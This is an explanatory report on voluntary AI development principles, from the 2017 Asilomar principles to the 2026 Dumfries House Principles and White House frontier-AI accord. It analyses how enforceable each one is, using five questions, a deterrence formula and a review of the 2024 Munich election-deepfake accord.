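# Voluntary AI development principles: what they promise, how they differ and how they can be enforced

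## What voluntary AI principles are and what would make one enforceable

Voluntary AI principles are published statements about how people should develop artificial intelligence, which developers endorse although no law requires them to. A list of these statements is a principle set. One of the earliest sets was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which contains 23 principles that came out of a conference in California. The Ditchley Foundation announced the latest set, the Dumfries House Principles, on 4 December 2026 in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

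Some sets contain only principles in the narrow sense, which state what should happen without naming who must bring it about. One of the Asilomar principles holds that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Other sets contain commitments, in which a named party says what it will or won't do. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promise to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. One can at least ask whether Amazon or Meta did so, but it is much harder to say who would have broken the Asilomar principle, or when.

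### Five kinds of document

Statements of values are the most general type. Besides Asilomar, the standard example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy governments. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up at the start (OECD, 2019). The text also calls on "AI actors", including companies, to follow it. The OECD can issue Decisions, which legally bind its members, but it chose a Recommendation, which it describes as a political commitment that carries an expectation of best efforts.

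A company charter is a document that a company writes alone about its own purpose and conduct. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had a Charter since 2018 (Euronews, 2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list of five principles in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). A charter may use the word "commit" freely, as OpenAI's does, but no outsider is a party to it.

Governments have also brokered pledges, usually by inviting companies to a meeting and announcing the result. Examples include the 2023 White House commitments, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies joined the last of these after a roundtable with President Trump in September 2026.

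Safety frameworks are narrower and more technical. A company uses one to state which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that are supposed to trigger a stated action. The company is again the sole author, though the idea of writing a framework can come from elsewhere. At Seoul, the leading developers that had not yet published one agreed to do so before the next summit, in France.

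Codes of practice backed by law are voluntary in a weaker sense. A company may decline to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, but the duties in the EU's AI Act still apply to it, as they do to signatories (Kroet, 2025, in Euronews). Signing gives a company a convenient way to show compliance, which the European Commission has agreed to accept. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

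The main sets between January 2017 and December 2026 are these:

| Date | Set | Drafter or convener | Endorsers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, with conference participants | 5,720 signatures to date | Statement of values |
| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | OpenAI | Company charter |
| May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD, with more than 50 experts | 42 countries at adoption | Statement of values |
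| July 2023 | Voluntary Commitments | White House (Biden) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Government-brokered pledge |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, others by February 2025 | Government-brokered pledge |
| Various; pledged at Seoul in May 2024 | Individual safety frameworks | Each company | The same company | Safety framework |
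| July 2025 | Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI | European Commission | About 26 companies at first | Code backed by law |
| April 2026 | "Our principles" | Altman | OpenAI | Company principles |
| By July 2026 | Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content | European Commission | About 190 organisations | Code backed by law |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | White House (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Government-brokered pledge |
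| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, after a meeting King Charles III convened | Contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others; the announcement lists no signatories | Statement of values |

### How the Asilomar principles came about

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. It brought academics and industry figures together at Asilomar in early January 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose three founders took part, described the event as a sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and called the Asilomar principles a major outcome (CSER, 2017).

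The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes several rounds of drafting. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and dangers, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and looked for overlaps. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and heavily revised the list in response. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the text, added principles and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported. Discussion was often contentious, Gizmodo Australia reported, and the organisers meant the 90% rule as a high bar.

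It was a high bar for agreement with the wording, which is easier to get than agreement to be held to it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told FLI that one of them "bothers me". It warns against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do, and Weld thought it hinted that superhuman AI was imminent and distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. He could consistently sign despite this objection because signing required nothing further.

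The signatures were also personal and did not commit the signatories' employers. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Google's Jeff Dean among the signatories, and mentions research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. By 2023 the list had 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, and the institute's website still invites visitors to add their names.

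California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles once and nearly did so a second time. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley's resolution, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018), passed the Assembly in June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against. It recites all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values, but the only action it orders is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the resolution's author. Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento political newspaper, explains that California resolutions lack the force of law and do not go to the governor. FLI acknowledged at the time that the principles set up no enforceable policies.

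In 2023 another assemblyman introduced a nearly identical text. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) passed the Assembly 74 to 0, went to the Senate's judiciary committee that August and never left it, so only the 2018 resolution was adopted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) analysis lists no organisation registered for or against the 2023 measure, which is unsurprising because the text required nothing of anyone.

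### Five questions and a sum

A commitment is enforceable when someone other than the party that made it can detect a breach and penalize it. This is broader than the usual legal sense, which requires a court to be willing to act, because a customer can also penalize a breach by canceling a contract. Five questions can help determine whether a commitment is enforceable. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day, promises to give an outside laboratory eight weeks to test each new model before release.

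1. Who is bound? The company that made the promise. A text about what "developers" should do would leave this open.
2. To do what? To hand over the model and wait eight weeks. "Adequate testing" would leave the company to decide what was adequate.
3. Who can see whether it was done? The laboratory knows when it received the model, and everyone knows when the model went on sale.
4. Who may act on a breach? Perhaps a regulator, a court or a large customer. The promise as worded gives no one this role, and many real ones share the gap.
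5. What does a breach cost? It could be a fine, damages, lost business or a bad week in the newspapers.

The Asilomar principles fail the first question. The OECD's Recommendation does somewhat better on the third, since it instructs a committee to report regularly on how governments are carrying it out, which the committee did in 2024. But a government that ignores the Recommendation faces no legal penalty.

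Good answers to all five questions still do not guarantee that the company will keep its word, because breaking it may be worth the price. The economics of crime supplies a simple condition for deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the breach and act on it, *C* what the breach then costs the company, and *G* what the company gains by it. The threat deters only if

*p* × *C* > *G*.

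Suppose skipping the eight weeks of testing would earn the developer an extra $40 million because it would reach the market before a rival. There is a one-in-five chance that the breach is discovered and acted on, which would cost the developer $100 million. The expected cost is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, so the developer does better by breaking the promise. If closer inspection raises the chance to one in two, the expected cost rises to $50 million and the promise is worth keeping. If the chance stays at one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the promise worth keeping.

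Because the two terms multiply, there is no deterrent if no one can discover a breach, however severe the penalty, or if discovery has no consequences. The chance *p* also covers two steps, spotting a breach and acting on it. If outsiders would spot half of all breaches and someone would act on half of those, *p* is one in four, the expected cost in the example falls to $25 million, and cheating is profitable again.

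This calculation is a simplification because it assumes that the company cares only about money and knows its chances of getting caught. Some executives will keep a promise because they believe in it, and others will misjudge the risk. The calculation also assumes that a large enough penalty exists. If moving first would give the company a lasting lead over every competitor, the gain *G* could exceed any penalty it could pay.

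### Why some prefer voluntary principles and others distrust them

The plainest argument for voluntary principles is that they can be adopted quickly. In July 2023 seven companies took on the White House commitments "immediately", while the administration was still preparing an executive order and had yet to pursue legislation. But voluntary principles can also be slow. The OECD agreed to form its expert group in May 2018 and took a year to reach a non-binding Recommendation.

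Voluntary principles are also easier to change. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content, and updated its principles six months later. A treaty or statute would probably have taken longer to amend. A pledge can also apply across borders, where no single legislature has authority. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had joined the Seoul commitments.

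Supporters often add that voluntary principles can let governments see which duties are workable before making them law. The September 2026 accord allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an Asilomar signatory, similarly called the Seoul commitments an important step that would "obviously" need regulation alongside, according to Tech Monitor.

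Critics doubt that the second step will follow. Duball read the same accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. If that is right, a voluntary promise can delay the law it was supposed to prepare for, because politicians can point to the promise in the meantime. The accord's wording fits either outcome, since "may make sense" sets no date.

The more basic complaint is that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". That partly answers the fourth question but leaves the fifth open. Max Tegmark of FLI, the organisation behind Asilomar, argued in February 2026 that people's safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that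 lawmakers should write the limits into law.

Tegmark's phrase points to another problem, that whoever makes a promise usually picks its terms. A company can choose duties it already meets or wording loose enough to fit whatever it does next, and if it wrote the document alone, it can rewrite it alone. Altman's 2026 principles openly present readiness to change position as the only way to cope with an unpredictable future, and they promise transparency about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. This is a real commitment that outsiders can check, but it leaves OpenAI free to drop any of its other commitments as long as it explains the change.

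## Reading a principle as a duty that can be checked

The five questions are easier to answer if the reader first searches the text for eight elements. Suppose the developer in the earlier example wrote out its promise of outside testing in full:

> From 1 March 2027, Company X will give Laboratory Y access to each new model at least eight weeks before selling it, and will publish the date on which access began. X may shorten the period only to fix a security flaw in a model already on sale, and will announce the shorter period within a day of making the change. X may change this promise only after giving six months' public notice.

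The procedure is to look for each element in turn and, where one is missing, to ask what its absence costs.

1. Find the party bound, which here is Company X. If the text names no one, no one can break it. Passive sentences often hide this gap, as in "models should be tested before release", where the reader cannot tell who owes the test.
2. Find the verb. "Will" promises a result, "aim to" promises only an attempt, and "should" expresses a view about what is right. Internet engineers settled the matter for their own documents in 1997, when Scott Bradner defined "must" as an absolute requirement and "should" as one that a person may set aside for good reason. AI principle sets have no such convention, so a company that wrote "should" can miss the target and still maintain that it kept its word.
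3. Find the act. An outsider ought to be able to tell whether it happened, as with handing over a model. With words such as "robust" or "appropriate", the company decides what satisfies them.
4. Find the trigger, the event that brings the duty into play. Without one, the company chooses when the duty applies. Even the example is weak here, since X could call a large upgrade a new version of an old model and skip the test.
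5. Find the date. A company with no deadline is never late, however long it waits.
6. Find the evidence that the company has to show, and to whom. Anyone can compare the date X publishes with the date of sale. Without that duty, detection depends on leaks and journalists, and *p* in the earlier formula falls.
7. Find the exceptions. A vague one, such as "where feasible", can cancel the whole duty. Having none can also be costly, because a company that meets a real emergency will make its own exception, and outsiders will struggle to tell that from cheating.
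8. Find the clause on amendment. If there is none, the company can usually withdraw the promise the day before it would have broken it, and so avoid even the embarrassment of a breach.

The party element identifies who is bound. The verb, act, trigger, date and exceptions define what that party has to do, and the evidence determines who can check whether it did. But the power to act on a breach, and the consequences of one, often depend on things outside the text, such as a statute or a contract with a customer. For example, X's promise has all eight elements but gives no one the power to penalize X.

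### What surveys of AI guidelines found

Earlier guidelines often lacked these elements. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), and sorted their contents under 11 values. No value appeared in all 84. The most common were transparency, in 73, and justice and fairness, in 68. Documents that used the same word differed over what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Many called for "responsible AI", but few defined responsibility, and they disagreed over whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or industry.

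*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, covers 634 soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019, which they define as programmes that set expectations governments cannot directly enforce. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing their contents. The share with working mechanisms may be even lower, because a mechanism that exists on paper may never operate.

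A later review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles. Nearly all of the documents lacked legal force. These surveys all predate the texts of 2026, whose drafters could in principle have learned from the older documents.

### Three texts under the five questions

The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk, the Dumfries House Principles and the White House accord of September 2026 give very different answers:

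| Question | Asilomar principle 21 (2017) | Dumfries House Principles (2026) | White House accord (2026), with its December deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | No one | No named company | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| To do what? | Plan for risks and reduce them, in proportion to their expected impact | Respect ten broad values | Run safety controls, check them internally, hire an outside auditor and set up board oversight |
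| Who can see whether it was done? | No one in particular | No one in particular | Mainly the company's own board and auditor; the public can see whether it announces a roadmap |
| Who may act on a breach? | No one | No one | No one under the accord itself; public agencies where a breach also violates existing law |
| What does a breach cost? | At most, embarrassment | At most, embarrassment | Bad publicity and perhaps the administration's displeasure; no stated penalty |

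### Asilomar principle 21

Asilomar principle 21 holds that the risks of AI, above all catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to their expected impact. "Must" is stronger than the "should" in most of the other Asilomar principles. But the grammatical subject is "risks", and the sentence doesn't specify who must plan for and mitigate them, so the duty could fall to a developer, a government or a university.

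It is also unclear what the principle requires a company to do. One meeting with written minutes could count as planning. Efforts must be "commensurate" with expected impact, which means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but people disagree enormously about the probability. Suppose two companies build similar models, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand while the other puts it at one in a million. Because each company relies on its own estimate, the second could make a thousandth of the effort and both could say that they complied.

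The principle has no trigger, date, required evidence, exceptions or amendment clause. Signing it adds little, because the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* describes a signature only as support for an "open letter".

To make principle 21 a commitment, a company could write something like: "Before we train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power, we will publish our estimate of the chance that it causes over 1,000 deaths, the measures we have taken to reduce that chance, and a named outside reviewer's opinion of both." Critics could reasonably object to the computing threshold, which is a crude guide to danger, or to the figure of 1,000. The promise would also need a penalty for breaking it. But on the day training began, the reviewer and the company's staff would know whether the company had published all three items, and the public could find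 out once the company disclosed when training started.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation developed this text in confidential talks that followed King Charles III's meeting with AI leaders at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The ten principles, as summarised by Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, are in substance:

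- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier of development is common sense.
- Power over AI should not go unaccountable.
- Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
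- AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
- AI can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

The first of these describes AI, so no one can breach it. The rest are more about conduct, but the subject of most is AI, its benefits or humans in general. The account in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) does name developers as the ones addressing unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". That identifies an industry but no particular company, and "address" could mean almost anything from halting a project to commissioning a report.

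Small changes in reporting can make such a text look firmer than it is. In ABC News's version, AI "must be" safe, honest and transparent by design. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports instead that developers "will build" such models. This second version is a commitment because it names who is promising to do what, whereas the first only states a requirement on AI. The first is closer to the description given by the publisher, the Ditchley Foundation, which presents the principles as human values and limits for judging choices and says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

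Reports also differ on whether companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman reported in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "agreed to" the principles. Thesis9 wrote in *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) that the companies "put their names to" them.

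The organisers describe something weaker. Ditchley's announcement refers to participants from the companies who contributed to developing the principles. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, likewise thanks contributors on behalf of the estate that hosted the summit and mentions no signatories. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories.

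The organisers' account deserves the most weight, because a foundation that had obtained the signatures of Google and OpenAI would have had good reason to announce them. Most likely, company representatives helped to draft the principles and some then praised them in public. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said "we welcome" them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them an important initiative, but neither remark is a promise to follow them.

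Even if everyone had signed the principles, most of the five questions would still be open. The King said at the launch that the principles' underlying idea "places obligations on all of us", but an obligation on everyone doesn't give any particular person a task or a deadline. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came closer to assigning specific duties when he said that engineers had to turn the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

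The likely consequence for a company that ignores the principles is that critics will quote them back at it, as Thesis9 points out. That may be slightly embarrassing, particularly after a photograph at Buckingham Palace. But the wording is so broad that the company can usually reply that it does serve people and the environment.

### The White House accord

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026 is much closer to a set of duties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the people who signed beside President Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 White House commitments and sent people to help with the Dumfries House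 text.

By December some reports, including The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), were naming SpaceX instead of xAI. Musk signed for xAI, an AI developer that his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026, so both names refer to the same participant. The difference could still matter in a dispute, because a subsidiary's signature does not automatically bind its parent. SpaceX's part in setting the December deadlines makes it harder for the company to disown them.

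Each company promised to do four things:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that prevent the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working as intended;
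- designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors.

This version names specific parties and acts, so an outsider could in principle establish whether a company has an auditor or a board committee, but not whether it has shown "prudence". The weakest part is the auditor's standard, which is whether the controls work as the company intended. Suppose a company's only control on biological threats is a filter that blocks a list of words. An auditor who finds that the filter blocks every word on the list could truthfully give the control a clean report, even though a user could get around it with a synonym.

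*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the accord to include rules for auditors, partly so that careful firms do not lose business to careless ones. Even supporters of self-regulation see gaps. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

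By calling the accord "morally binding", Trump conceded that it is not legally binding. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also quotes a comparison of the document to a constitution. That comparison overstates the accord's force, since a constitution usually comes with courts that can apply it. Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but their powers come from existing law and the accord adds nothing to them. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

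#### The December deadlines

At first the accord had no dates. That changed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the resulting schedule, to which the last column below adds what each item would let an outsider check:

| Deadline | What each company undertook | What an outsider could check |
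|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether it has one, if the company or the auditor discloses this |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it announced them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
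| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and review compliance | Little, since trying is enough |

The dates are an improvement because readers can now check whether a company has missed a deadline. Announcing a roadmap is the easiest item to check, because an announcement has to be public. The board item gained a date, but the commitment became weaker. In September the companies promised to designate a committee to oversee the controls. In December they added a date for the committee's work but said only that they "aim to" do it, so a company whose directors have not met by 31 January can say that it tried.

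One of the three large gaps that remain in the accord is its scope. The controls have to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and the word "like" leaves the list open. A critic could argue that the list includes nuclear weapons or mass manipulation, while a company could argue that it only has to cover the three named areas. An open list can be useful where a court or regulator will decide what else belongs on it, but here each company decides for itself, at least until the roadmaps appear.

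The audits also have no completion deadline, as Stan notes. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and an auditor hired on 30 December could report in March or in 2029, by which time the company might have replaced the models that the auditor examined. The reports then go to a committee of the company's own board. A better commitment would specify the period the audit covers, set a date for the report and require the auditor to publish at least the conclusion.

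The remaining gap is that no consequence has been announced for missing a deadline. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that it has no penalties for lateness. Without an announced penalty, "binding" can only mean that the companies have agreed to the dates.

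The task force is the most obvious candidate to act on a breach. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But if one of the six has no auditor on 1 January 2027, the accord provides no next step. The task force can complain in public, or its members can look for a violation of a law their own agencies already enforce.

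## Comparing the promises on elections and civic processes

Asilomar principle 17, "Non-subversion", is about the power that comes from controlling "highly advanced" AI. That power should respect and strengthen the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy, and should not subvert them. The principle does not specify who owes this duty or which kind of subversion it covers.

On one reading, the danger is that someone uses AI to manipulate citizens, for example by faking a candidate's speech or giving voters the wrong polling date. The election still takes place, but voters are misinformed. On the other reading, the danger is that whoever controls AI gains power that elections, courts and legislatures can no longer check. For example, a president who wants to carry out an unlawful order would normally need thousands of officials, some of whom would refuse or tell the press. If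 a company's AI agents could do the same work, the president would not need those officials, or have to deceive voters.

The wording fits the second reading better, since it is about the power that comes from controlling AI. It is also doubtful whether a cheap video generator counts as "highly advanced". Even so, most later promises about elections deal with manipulation, perhaps because a fake video is easier to recognise than excessive power.

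### Hibbard's objection

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017), Bill Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar principles and cited principle 17 as one example of their ambiguity. He argued that the principle could mean many different things because people disagree about what a healthy society is. Unless the public can see what AI systems are doing, it has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principle reasonably, and such trust has been misplaced many times in history.

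Hibbard also worried about manipulation. Many internet services are free because clients pay to show users persuasive messages, some of them political. He expected that if this business model continued once AI companions were smarter than people, it would produce rival communities, each with extremely uniform opinions. He proposed making the purpose and means of every advanced AI system public. He answered the objection that this would help malicious developers by arguing that they would still need large amounts of data and computing power, which would make them detectable.

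He was right about the wording. If a chatbot steered people away from extremist candidates, one party might say it was defending democracy while another would call it subversion, and a company trying to obey principle 17 would have to take a side. People disagree much less about particular acts: hardly anyone defends giving voters the wrong election date, whatever their idea of a healthy society. A drafter can therefore avoid much of the problem by naming acts. That is harder on the second reading, because people also disagree about how much power is too much.

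Hibbard's remedy would let outsiders see what a company was doing, but it would not settle what counts as a breach or who may act on one. It could also be dangerous if "means" included the trained model, since anyone who obtained the model could try to remove its safeguards.

### What the other sets promise

The other principle sets divide along the same line:

| Set | Manipulation of citizens | Power that escapes civic checks |
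|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, updated 2024) | AI actors should respect democratic values; the update adds misinformation that AI amplifies | Only by implication |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Not mentioned | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Organisations should not build or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values | Only by implication |
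| White House commitments (2023) and Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies will help users recognise AI-made content; no mention of elections | Silent |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None of the four promises mentions elections | Silent |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | No election duty in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement | Power over AI should not go unaccountable |

The Group of Seven, a club of large, wealthy democracies, wrote the Hiroshima code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's line on democratic values is more direct than the OECD's because it names something organisations should not do. But it still relies on "should", and the word "undermine" raises Hibbard's problem again.

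Of these texts, only the Charter contains a promise by a named company about concentrated power. But OpenAI decides what counts as "unduly" concentrating power. If it sold a powerful model to a single government, it could argue that the sale strengthened a democracy, and the Charter contains no test that critics could use to disprove this.

Company usage policies are more specific, though they mainly restrict customers. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared them in June 2026. OpenAI's election statement prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure and suggests that it may tolerate other uses by campaigns, whereas its formal policy bans any use for political campaigning. A campaign that asks ChatGPT to edit one speech therefore breaks the formal policy but probably not the statement.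 OpenAI also decided not to accept political advertising during the 2026 cycle, which is a promise about its own conduct and easy to check. (It lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk category in its Frontier Governance Framework as well.)

Anthropic has similar prohibitions and has reported testing how its models respond to legitimate and illegitimate election requests. Google's elections page points to rules for search, advertising and YouTube but does not discuss specific safeguards against making deceptive content with its Gemini, Nano Banana or Veo tools. Meta's statement covers labels on AI-made advertising but gives no information about safeguards in Meta's own AI models. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI.

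When a customer breaks one of these policies, only the customer is in breach. The company has at most promised to enforce the policy, usually without stating how often it will look for violations or what share it expects to catch. Some companies do enforce their policies. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories. But outsiders learned of this from OpenAI and cannot tell how many similar operations it missed.

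### The Munich accord of 2024

Technology companies made their most detailed joint promise on elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 companies at the signing. The number later reached 27. Eleven of them develop AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Stability AI, Inflection AI, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research. TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn run social networks, and McAfee, Trend Micro and Gen sell security software. The other nine are Adobe, Arm, GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, Nota, Truepic, TrueMedia and Zefr.

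The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines its subject, "Deceptive AI Election Content", fairly well. The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, words or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures. It also covers AI-generated content that gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The accord excludes models intended for research or mainly for business customers.

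The companies made eight commitments, most of which contain wording that is easy to satisfy:

| Commitment | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Develop and use technology to reduce the risks, such as watermarks | Companies are "working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate" |
| Assess models for election risks | No deadline, and no duty to publish the result |
| Detect deceptive content on their platforms | "Seeking to" |
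| Deal with the content they detect | "Seeking to appropriately address" it, with care for satire and political expression |
| Share good practice and tools with other companies | "Exploring pathways" is enough for tools |
| Tell the public how they handle such content | Publishing policies is only an example |
| Keep engaging with civil society and experts | "Continuing", so existing contacts may be enough |
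| Support public awareness | Education campaigns are only an example |

None of the accord's eight commitments is a promise to refuse to generate the content. The closest is a separate goal, "Prevention", which mentions "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions". Because of the "and/or", a company that only paid for research would satisfy it. The accord names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

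#### The assessment a year later

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published in February 2025, reviewed how well the signatories had kept their commitments. It drew on three opportunities for companies to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and the centre's own request to all 27 signatories that December. Each time, the reviewers rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported. They used the company's best rating on each commitment as its overall score for that commitment, and excluded commitments that did not fit its business. For example, they did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

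About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the centre. Across the three occasions, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time.

Many answers were vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures for detecting it. Google did better on public education, citing election information panels and €25 million for media literacy and fact-checking. In the Brennan Center's (2025) individual ratings, Anthropic met four commitments, partly met three and failed on public education, which it had not addressed in any report.

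These ratings measure what companies reported, which may differ from what they did. The reviewers accepted every claim as truthful without verifying it, according to the Brennan Center's method note, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). A company that exaggerated could therefore score well, and one that didn't report its good work would score badly. Nearly two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report on that occasion. The review is good evidence that many signatories neglected their promise of transparency, but weak evidence of whether they kept the other seven commitments.

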